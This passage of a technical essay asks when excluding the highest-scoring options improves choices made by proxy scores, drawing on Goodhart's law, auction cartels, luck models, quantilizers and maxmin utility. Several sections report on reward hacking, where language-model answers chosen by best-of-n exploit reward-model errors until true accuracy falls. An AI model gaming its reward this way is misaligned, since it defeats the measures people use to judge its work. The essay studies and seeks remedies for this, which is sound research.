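| Score | m, errors only for mediocre actions | m, same errors for all actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |

The commenter's main point still holds after the correction, because expected value no longer rises without limit. Leaving out the highest-scoring actions also helps at scores that a chooser might really see. When an action is picked at random from those scoring above 1.5, excluding those above 3 raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.81. The harm comes from scoring the best actions more accurately, because they lose the lucky overestimates that would have kept them ahead of mediocre actions with inflated scores. Light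 tails therefore do not ensure high value unless something also limits how the errors depend on true value.

### What high scorers give up

The relationship between score and true value can change at high scores because the score omits something that extreme actions sacrifice, because it was accurate only for ordinary actions, or because someone or something exploits the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "extremal" for selection that reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, and "adversarial" for cases where an agent with different goals causes the relationship to collapse. It treats random error ("regressional") and the effects of the chooser's own interventions ("causal") separately. These labels help classify the errors, but they do not show whether the highest-scoring actions are worse than those just below them.

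In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how optimizing a proxy sacrifices the goods it omits. In their example, the designers of a content platform care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system keeps improving such a proxy and settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute a little more and raise the proxy further.

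If the attributes cannot fall below zero and the platform makes the best use of all its resources, a proxy score of s leaves √(200 − s²) for diversity and well-being combined.

| Proxy score | Diversity plus well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.14 | 0 | 14.1 |

Most of the loss comes at the end, so leaving out only a few of the highest-scoring actions would avoid most of it. But this holds only for platforms with no slack. If most candidate designs waste resources, the high scorers may waste less and be better on every attribute. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* similarly objects that the model assumes there are no gains on several attributes at once.

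Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising the proxy eventually makes true value arbitrarily low. Neth objects that this condition requires the omitted attributes to be able to fall far enough and excludes any utility function with a minimum, although a proxy can surely do harm even when utility is bounded below. Neth's own condition, "Actual Balance", requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves true value lower than it started. This is a good argument against maximising the proxy, but it leaves open whether the top 1% of actions is worse than the next 9%, since true value may start to decline at proxy scores well below both groups.

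*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems that account for all the attributes people care about, and still finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic.

### Scores that worked on ordinary actions

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a system trained to maximise speed produced worse commutes than the ordinary driving it started from. The correlation held in the states that ordinary driving produces but broke down in the unusual states that training led to.

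However, high scorers are not necessarily worse when a measure fails outside its familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Someone looking for the windiest site should still start with the highest readings, since the wind there is even stronger than the gauges show.

Even deliberately mismatched goals often cause no reversal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired true and proxy rewards at random in small simulated environments and trained agents on the proxies with increasing intensity. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on the environments they chose, but it suggests that knowing a score is faulty is not enough to conclude that the highest-scoring actions are bad.

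### The break-even rate of harmful actions

How many harmful actions at the top would justify a trim? Take standard normal scores that are exactly right, except that a share p of the top 1% of actions are harmful and worth −20. With accurate scores alone, the averages were 2.67 for the top 1% and 1.65 for the band between the 90th and 99th percentiles, so trimming now pays when

(1 − p) × 2.67 − 20p < 1.65,

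which means when p exceeds about 4.5%. More generally, if a harmful action is worth −H, the break-even rate is

p* = (2.67 − 1.65) / (2.67 + H).

If a share r of the actions in the band are harmful too, the rate at the top has to exceed p* + (1 − p*)r.

| Value of a harmful action | Break-even rate, none in the band | 1% of the band harmful | 5% of the band harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
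| −20 | 4.5% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| −100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If the harm is moderate, leaving out the top actions raises expected value only when harmful actions are several percentage points more common at the top than in the band. If the harm is enormous, almost any excess is enough, but choosing from the band may also be a bad policy. For example, if harmful actions are worth −1,000 and make up 5% of the band, the trimmed policy has an expected value of about −48.

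These rates are hard to detect in the pool as a whole. With harmful actions worth −20 and none in the band, only about one action in 2,200 is harmful at the break-even point, and the correlation between score and true value is still 0.90. Ordinary performance therefore gives little evidence of whether p is 1% or 10%.

### A wider search finds more exploits

A search for high scores can exploit errors in the scoring without anyone intending it. Drug researchers use docking programs to score how well molecules fit a target protein. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that some molecules reach the top because approximations in the scoring happen to favour them. When they scored 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, the program had used the wrong chemical form for more than 98% of the top 100. Below the top 100,000, such artefacts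 almost disappeared.

They explain the effect of library size with arithmetic. If 0.001% of molecules are artefacts that score higher than every other molecule, a library of a million contains 10 and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the 100 highest-scoring molecules wastes a tenth of its tests in the first case and all of them in the second. The artefacts fill the same top fraction of both libraries, but the laboratory's q falls from 0.01% to 0.00001%. Excluding the top 0.001% would remove the artefacts from either library.

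Lyu and colleagues suggest a milder remedy of picking 20 molecules from each of five ranges that extend down to the millionth rank. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It should reduce the chance of picking true binders only slightly, because the top million molecules out of a billion may have similar scores and similar chances of binding. Going much further down would reduce it more. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that laboratory success rates rose as docking scores improved, so the ranking is informative over most of its range.

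### When exploiters know the cut

Unlike molecules, applicants can change their scores in response to a cutoff. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), candidates manipulate a score only if the benefit outweighs the effort. Under a simple pass mark, they have no reason to raise their scores above it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that candidates close to the mark choose manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement that is certain to work. Candidates who manipulate their scores may therefore cluster at the bottom of the accepted range, where excluding the highest scorers would not remove them.

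An upper cut-off gives anyone who would have scored above it a reason to keep their score below it. Suppose that in the break-even example, 10% of the top 1% are plans worth −20 from applicants who exploit the score, and that the foundation keeps the same two cut-offs when these applicants respond.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.53 |
| Trimmed band, exploiters stay above the cut | 1.65 |
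| Trimmed band, all exploiters move below the cut | 1.42 |

In the last row, the foundation rejects only honest plans and keeps all the harmful ones. Trimming stops raising expected value once slightly more than half of the exploiters have moved.

In Italy, firms bid for public works by offering discounts on a maximum price, and very large discounts may come from firms that cannot deliver. Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, found that when the largest discount won, later renegotiation cost the buyers at least half of what they had saved through lower winning prices. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, describe the rule Italy used for most smaller contracts, which eliminated suspiciously large discounts. Officials set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averaged the rest. They then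 averaged the remaining discounts above that figure, and the highest discount below this second average won. With fifty bids of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%, the two averages are 25.5% and 35.5%, so the 35% bid wins.

If every firm submits one bid, the only equilibrium is for all of them to offer no discount. If one firm alone offered a discount, it would be eliminated, but by staying at zero it has an equal chance of winning at the full price. A group that controls several bids, however, can move the cut. In an auction with fifty bids, the group might place one just above zero and six higher, which raises the second average and makes the lowest of its seven bids the winner. In Turin, a court identified eight cartels that bid this way. Their 95 firms made up no more than a tenth of the market but won about 80% of the region's auctions between 2000 and 2003.

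Competition between such groups at least kept discounts above zero. In a later sample, winning discounts averaged 13% under the trimming rule and 29% when the largest discount won, although the gap overstates the savings because of renegotiation, and the two kinds of auction attracted different firms. When the largest discount won, firms further from the site, which presumably had higher costs, offered smaller discounts. This relationship disappeared under the trimming rule, which suggests that bids became much less informative about costs. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2017) estimates that the rule fails to select the lowest-priced bidder about two-thirds of the time.

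Keeping the cut secret might slow such responses. But *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to manipulate a rule they cannot see, and that past decisions can reveal it. Italian authorities had to publish auction results, and defendants in Turin said everyone in the market knew most discounts would be near 17% or 18%.

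## Cases in which the top scorers did worse

Published cases of top scorers who did worse come from music charts, surveys, simulated firms and the outputs of language models. Some show only regression to the mean. In others, m, the expected true value at each score, levels off. Leaving out the top scorers can be justified only if m actually falls.

### Success that feeds on itself

In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described a model in which the top performers are not the most able. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains it in a review of similar models. An agent's results depend on ability and on how strongly early results influence later ones, as when a song's first listeners attract more listeners. Agents differ little in ability but a lot in the strength of this reinforcement. When reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can grow into an extreme result,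 so an extreme result indicates strong reinforcement more than high ability. In the model, agents just below the top have the highest expected ability and the best expected future performance.

A small example has the same structure. Suppose each musician in a group releases ten singles. Half the musicians have an ability of 40%, meaning a 40% chance of a hit, and the other half have an ability of 60%. For nine musicians in ten, each single succeeds or fails independently, but for the rest, the last nine singles repeat the result of the first.

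| Hits out of ten | Share of all musicians | Share of these whose first single decided everything | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.6% | 0% | 57% |
| 8 | 5.9% | 0% | 58% |
| 9 | 1.9% | 0% | 59% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 95% | 52% |

A random pick among musicians with at least eight hits has an average ability of 56.1%. Leaving out those with ten hits raises it to 58.6%. This is another mixture of reliable and unreliable scores, and the improvement depends on having both. If the first single decided every career, musicians with ten hits would still have a higher average ability (52%) than those with none (48%).

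Liu and Tsay illustrate the model with Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged a position of only about 40 to 45 with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so Liu and Tsay advise record labels to sign these acts instead. Ordinary disappointment could explain why the top acts fell to the forties, but the better results of the acts below them point to a real fall in m.

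That fall is in average chart position, which may not be what a label values. An act whose next single is equally likely to reach number 1 or number 90 has a worse average position than an act that always reaches number 30, but it may sell far more records. The advice to sign the second-best acts was inferred from the chart data rather than tested in a trial with labels. It may be good advice for a different reason, since rivals who mistake luck for talent will bid up the price of the biggest stars.

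Liu and Tsay also cite research in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Employers value cognitive ability, but this finding does not show that the highest earners are worse at their jobs.

Two older models in the review, both by James March, give less support for trimming. In the first, from 1977, repeated promotion removes the least skilled managers until the survivors are all very skilled and hard to tell apart. Careers then depend mostly on chance, as March found in data on Wisconsin school superintendents. Liu and Tsay say expected merit in this model probably levels off beyond some degree of success, so trimming among the most successful would change little. In the second, from 1991, many firms compete for first place, and the winner is probably the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. This weakens the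 link between winning and merit but doesn't necessarily reverse it.

In Liu and Tsay's own study, votes fell in the middle of the citation range. They asked academics in management and psychology which papers had the most impact and compared the votes with citation counts. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, more citations could go with fewer votes. They call the survey exploratory, and votes are an imperfect measure of impact. Their explanation is that many papers in this range are mediocre but had early luck, such as a famous author or a timely topic, while papers with slightly fewer citations include good work that was unlucky at first. Someone who accepted this pattern would skip the moderately highly cited papers and keep the most cited ones.

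### Survivors of repeated selection

Selection over many rounds can also go too far. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. Each firm has a skill of 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck, both of which are fixed for the firm's life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

When luck was normally distributed, the proportion of highly skilled firms rose over time. When luck followed a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very heavy tails, the proportion rose at first but eventually fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20. These results are averages over 10,000 runs.

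The reason is visible in m, which here is the probability that a firm with a given performance is highly skilled. Bayes' rule gives these figures for new firms:

| Performance | Normal luck | Student luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.5% |

Only firms with extreme performance survive for very long, and when luck follows a Student's t-distribution, extreme performance is weak evidence of skill. Someone who picks at random among new firms above a performance threshold has the best chance of getting a highly skilled firm, 66.7%, when the threshold is 1, which includes the top 37.5%. Leaving out the top 1% of all firms raises this chance only to 67.1%, while leaving out the top 10% raises it to 70.0%.

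The fall in the proportion of highly skilled firms depends on luck persisting across periods. When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck in every period, the proportion kept rising, even when luck followed a Student's t-distribution. In that case, a firm that survives 100 periods has passed 100 separate tests, none of which required an extreme performance. In a third version, where each period's luck added to the luck of earlier periods, the proportion eventually fell if enough firms left in each period.

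The simulations directly compare older and younger surviving firms, so they test the advice to learn from the younger ones, though only within the model. They do not show how often luck in real industries is both persistent and heavy-tailed.

### What a best-of-n curve reveals

Language models provide more direct evidence because researchers can generate thousands of answers to one problem and check which are correct. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer or which are correct.

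Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at percentile u of the score distribution, so that Q is the curve m plotted against rank instead of score. The chance that all n answers fall below percentile u is uⁿ, so the expected true value of the chosen answer is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

*Whether or Where?* uses this formula to prove that V(n) has no more peaks and troughs than Q. If more sampling makes the chosen answers worse, Q must fall somewhere. An extra answer replaces the current choice only if it scores higher. The true value then changes by Q at the new answer's percentile minus Q at the old one's, which is never negative if Q never falls.

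A fall in V(n) also shows that some form of trimming would help. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ never decreases as u rises, so best-of-n is equivalent to choosing a top fraction at random and then picking a random answer from it. A larger n makes smaller fractions more likely. If smaller top fractions always had averages at least as high as larger ones, V(n) could never fall. A fall in V(n) therefore means that the threshold average π also falls, so some trim would help.

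V(n) can keep rising even when the very highest-scoring answers are bad. Suppose the top 0.1% of answers are all wrong when they could all have been right. A bound in *Whether or Where?* implies that these errors lower the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 3 percentage points, because a sample of 32 rarely contains one of those answers. With n at 1,000, they could lower it by 63 points.

The best-known early evidence is a study of "over-optimization" by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, from 2022 and 2023. A larger reward model replaced human judges as the measure of "true" quality. As Kwa and colleagues summarise the result, stronger optimisation of small reward models eventually lowered true quality. The study covered both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. A decline in true quality under best-of-n selection implies that leaving out some of the top-scoring answers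 would help, but a decline during reinforcement learning doesn't, because training changes the model and therefore the base distribution of its answers.

### Which reward models failed

*Whether or Where?* (2026) looks for such falls in a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. It covers 13 learned reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming, or 65 combinations in all. In 59 of them, the four highest-scoring answers of the 32 were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. For four of the six, a remedy produced statistically reliable gains:

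| Reward model | Best n | Loss of accuracy by n = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling 7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Of the four, only Eurus's accuracy first rose and then reliably fell, by 1.8 to 10.0 points (95% interval). For the other three, choosing by score was worse than picking at random as soon as there was more than one option. Trimming the top scorers would help here, but a programmer would do better to stop using these scores for this task.

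In all six exceptions, the top four of the 32 answers were worse on average than the whole pool. By the exact test, picking at random from the other 28 would therefore have done better on average than picking at random from all 32. This is inferred from the averages, and the researchers did not try it as a policy on fresh data. In the other 59 combinations, the top four were compared only with the average of the whole pool, so they could still have been worse than the next few.

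A more controlled experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, all from one language model. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no accuracy curve fell by a statistically reliable amount. When Tulu, one of the four reward models, was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. Removing the question changed Tulu's top 1% of answers from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse.

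A further test did not show that the missing question caused the failure. When the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the conversation format, the fall was only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. The unusual format may therefore have caused part of the failure. A reward model can evidently have a sound upper tail in one format and a bad one in another, even when scoring the same answers.

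### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation that does not need heavy tails. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. A higher mean helps correct answers at every n, but a larger standard deviation helps wrong answers more and more as n grows. The two maxima are about equal when

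n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula then gives an n* of about 7.

| n | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
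|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 32 | 56% |
| 256 | 36% |

The chance that an answer is correct peaks at 69% at a score of 1.8 and falls to 12% at a score of 5. A random pick from the top 10% of scores is correct 62.2% of the time. Leaving out the top 1%, and so picking between the 90th and 99th percentiles, raises this to 64.5%, about as good as best-of-n with the ideal n. If the two standard deviations were equal, the curve would match the column for normal luck in the table of firms, and leaving out the top scores would only reduce expected value.

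Very strict selection can do worse than random choice because the spread of the errors depends on whether the answer is correct. *Whether or Where?* proves more generally that, when errors are normally distributed and vary more at one true value than at any other, very high scores come almost entirely from actions with that true value. In one of its simulations, where the worst actions had the most variable errors, best-of-n ended up doing worse than random selection. In one failing case, the score still ranked a random pair of actions correctly 83% of the time.

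Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores have this pattern, using six reward models and 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell, which means that m fell in those settings.

They take the difference in variance as possible evidence that such failures are common. It is weaker evidence than the falling curves, because a pool may be too small to reach the turning point. If the gap between the means in the example were 2 instead of 1, n* would be about 3,000. Pool size may partly explain why *Whether or Where?* found few failures in pools of 32 answers. The two studies also used different problems and mostly different reward models.

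### Reward models with ordinary tails

Heavy-tailed errors could also have caused these failures, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether two reward models' scores had heavy tails. A small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave approximately normal scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the words or word fragments that language models process). Starling 7B also gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Its scores for random sequences were harder to classify, and one outlier might indicate a heavy tail.

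Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also used a search method that looks for unusually high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take a system far from its original behaviour but raise its average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find higher scores.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, also assume that the upper tail of reward scores follows a normal distribution, citing earlier measurements on several combinations of models. They use this assumption to train language models for best-of-n selection with only a few samples per prompt. They optimize the expected highest score, which could keep rising while true quality fell.

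Neither result shows that m keeps rising, because both concern the scores, not the errors. Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors are unlikely when the scores have light tails, but light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are also independent of true value. They suggest that the earlier study found over-optimization because the errors depended on true value, though they add that its reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

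The later evidence supports the first explanation. Starling 7B, whose scores looked normal on ordinary text, is one of the reward models that did worse than random choice on Python problems. *Whether or Where?* also tested whether the spread of the highest scores could predict which combinations would benefit from a smaller n. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the spread scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing. The measured accuracy of the highest-scoring answers scored 0.98, and the reward model's overall ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones scored 0.97. An auditor therefore learns much more by checking some answers than by studying the shape of the scores.

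### Remedies that still favour the highest score

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested reduce selection pressure without excluding the top-scoring answers. The simplest is to sample fewer answers. Best-of-256 picks from the top 1% of answers 92% of the time, compared with 28% for best-of-32, 4% for best-of-4 and 10% for top-10% selection.

*Whether or Where?* used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points across the six that the reward model handled badly. A softer rule, which makes higher-ranked answers more likely without always choosing the first, did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points. Almost all the benefit therefore came from those six combinations.

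In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study a similar rule called soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). If β is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 2, an answer that scores 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0. They find that this softening reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward model is poor. But the highest-scoring answer is still the most likely choice, so the rule is a compromise between random choice and maximising rather than a way of trimming the top scorers.

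*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n must eventually make true quality worse. Its method, HedgeTune, searches for the strength of selection at which true quality peaks, which requires some answers of known quality. The paper reports that HedgeTune does significantly better than ordinary best-of-n.

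Yano and colleagues instead try to find the stopping point from the scores alone. After at least 32 answers, their method fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and n has passed the estimated n*. This improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The method works without checked answers only because it assumes which distribution is correct, and the scores cannot confirm that assumption.

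Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct a case in which best-of-n's expected loss relative to the best policy is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √(nε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. The loss comes from a bad answer that the reward model overrates. If one answer in a thousand is overrated by a full unit and every other score is exact, ε² is 0.001, but a sample of 1,000 answers includes an overrated one 63% of the time. They built this worst case for a proof, so it doesn't show how best-of-n usually performs. Their remedy is a pessimistic rule, one of a group of methods that lower scores that may be unreliable. Its performance does not get worse as n grows.

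*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also recommends pessimism, and its theoretical analysis indicates that choosing among fewer answers need not reduce the possible gain much. If true values are normally distributed, no rule for choosing among n answers can gain more on average than the expected highest of n normal draws. By the figures given earlier for the optimizer's curse, this limit is only half a standard deviation lower for ten answers than for thirty.

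How serious these failures are also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures best-of-n by its win rate, the chance that its answer is better than a competitor's, instead of by expected reward. The top scorers can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the foundation's example, a random pick from the top ten plans beats a plan worth 45 nine times out of ten, but the one disaster among the ten lowers the pick's expected value to 20. A study that reported only win rates would not show this loss.

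## Maxmin expected utility and when it excludes the top

A chooser who has no checked cases, and no assumptions about the errors that they trust, may have no single probability distribution to calculate with. Economists call this ambiguity. One response, used earlier for the foundation's possible disaster, is to find each policy's lowest expected value across the distributions that might be right, then pick the policy for which that value is highest. Whether this rule favours trimming depends on which errors the chooser thinks possible.

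### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because either black or red must have at least a 50% chance, and a bet on that colour should be at least as attractive as a bet on urn A.

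A set of probabilities can explain the preference for urn A. Suppose a person thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Either bet on urn B is then worth $30, and either bet on urn A is worth $50. Maxmin expected utility evaluates every choice this way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from six conditions on a person's preferences. An "act" here is an option whose result depends on unknown facts, such as a bet on urn B.

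| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent with one another |
| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with the same sure result does not change which is preferred |
| Continuity | No act is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still outweighs everything else |
| Monotonicity | An act that does at least as well whatever the facts are is at least as good |
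| Uncertainty aversion | If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either |
| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent between all acts |

The second condition is new. Ordinary expected utility theory requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, which rules out a preference for hedging. A person may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in urn B, yet prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two bets, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Mixing with a sure result provides no hedge, so it should not change the ranking.

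By the theorem, preferences satisfy the first five conditions if and only if the person has a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over that set. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) If the sixth condition also holds, only one such set fits the preferences. When the set contains every distribution possible in a statistical problem, the rule is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which is to minimise the largest expected loss.

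A person who accepts all six of the theorem's conditions must still decide which distributions to consider, that is, what errors the scores might contain. That decision determines whether to trim.

### A limit on the average overestimate

Suppose the foundation knows only that its scores exceed true values by at most k on average across the base distribution. Taylor (2016) shows in *Another view of quantilizers* that top-q selection then has the highest worst-case expected value.

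Let γ(a) be the chance of action a under the base distribution, p(a) its chance under the policy, and w(a) the ratio p(a)/γ(a), the multiple of the base chance. If δ(a) is the overestimate for action a, the policy's expected loss from overestimates is

Σ p(a)δ(a) = Σ γ(a)w(a)δ(a) ≤ k × (largest w).

The loss reaches this limit if all the overestimation falls on the action whose chance the policy raised most. A policy's guaranteed value is therefore its mean score minus k times its largest multiple. Among policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, the highest mean score comes from giving the top-scoring actions the full multiple of 1/q until the probabilities add up to 1. This is top-q selection, and its guarantee is

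mean score of the top fraction q − k/q.

For example, with 1,000 plans and k at 0.05, the worst case is that one plan is worth 50 less than its score and every other score is right. Top-10% selection has a 1% chance of picking that plan, so its expected loss is 0.5. Always funding the highest-scoring plan could lose the full 50.

The next table gives the guarantees if scores are standard normal and k is 0.05.

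| Policy | Mean score | Largest expected loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |
| Trimmed band, 90th to 99th percentile | 1.65 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

Trimming lowers the guarantee by about 0.16. Most of the loss comes from giving up the highest scores, and the rest from spreading the choice over fewer actions, each of which could be the bad one. Widening the band does not recover the loss. If the foundation excludes the top 1%, its best guarantee is 1.12, from a band that extends down to about the 87th percentile.

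The best q is about 10.5%. The guarantee then equals the lowest score selected, about 1.26, because adding an action raises the guarantee only if the action's score exceeds the current guarantee. The best q increases with the size of the possible errors, from about 2.6% when k is 0.01 to 31% when k is 0.2. Taylor also lets the chooser do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, the average score here, the foundation should act only if k is below about 0.40.

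### Scores that can also be too low

This limit counts only overestimates. If the foundation instead knows a limit on the average net error, underestimates on some plans can conceal larger overestimates on others. Carey extends Taylor's result to this case. If the average net overestimate is at most k and no score is more than c too low, the guarantee from top-q selection is

mean score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

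Top-q selection is still the best policy, but with k = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the best q rises to about 25% and the guarantee falls to 0.77. If underestimates have no limit, every policy except a plain draw from the base distribution could do arbitrarily badly.

The answer is very different if we instead assume that no score is more than c too high, though scores may be too low by any amount. Carey proves that the best guarantee then comes from either the highest-scoring action or the unselected base distribution. With c at 2, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans guarantees about 1.24 on average, compared with −0.05 for a draw from all the plans and −0.25 for top-10% selection. A chooser who knows that no score is much too high may therefore have no reason to quantilize, let alone trim.

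Trimming doesn't improve the guarantee for any of these sets of errors, because in each set the errors of any two equally common plans could be swapped. If a policy excludes a high-scoring plan and includes an equally common lower-scoring one, swapping their probabilities raises the mean score and leaves the largest possible loss unchanged. Trimming can therefore improve the guarantee only if the chooser thinks that high scores can be wrong in ways that lower scores cannot.

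Knowing the correlation between scores and true values does not favour trimming either. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base distribution. For a single choice, with scores and true values both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their guarantee is

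r × (mean score) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (mean score)²),

where χ² is the average of w² over the base distribution, minus 1. If r is 0.9 and scores are normal, top-10% selection guarantees 0.52 and the trimmed band only 0.30. For any given mean score, the guarantee is highest when χ² is smallest. This happens when the multiple w rises in a straight line with the score above some threshold, so the best policy makes the top actions even more likely than a quantilizer does.

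This set includes the earlier examples that combined a high correlation with large gains from trimming. But a maxmin chooser considers each policy's worst case separately, and the trimmed band also does badly in at least one case in the set.

### Larger errors at high scores

Suppose the foundation thinks its highest scores are the least reliable. It again limits the average overestimate to 0.05, but counts errors in the top 1% at a fifth of their size. An error there can therefore be five times as large as one elsewhere before it reaches the limit.

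| Policy | Chance of picking from the top 1% | Mean score | Largest expected loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, untrimmed | 10% | 1.75 | 2.50 | −0.75 |
| Trimmed band | 0% | 1.65 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Top 10%, with the top 1% thinned out | 2.2% | 1.68 | 0.54 | 1.13 |

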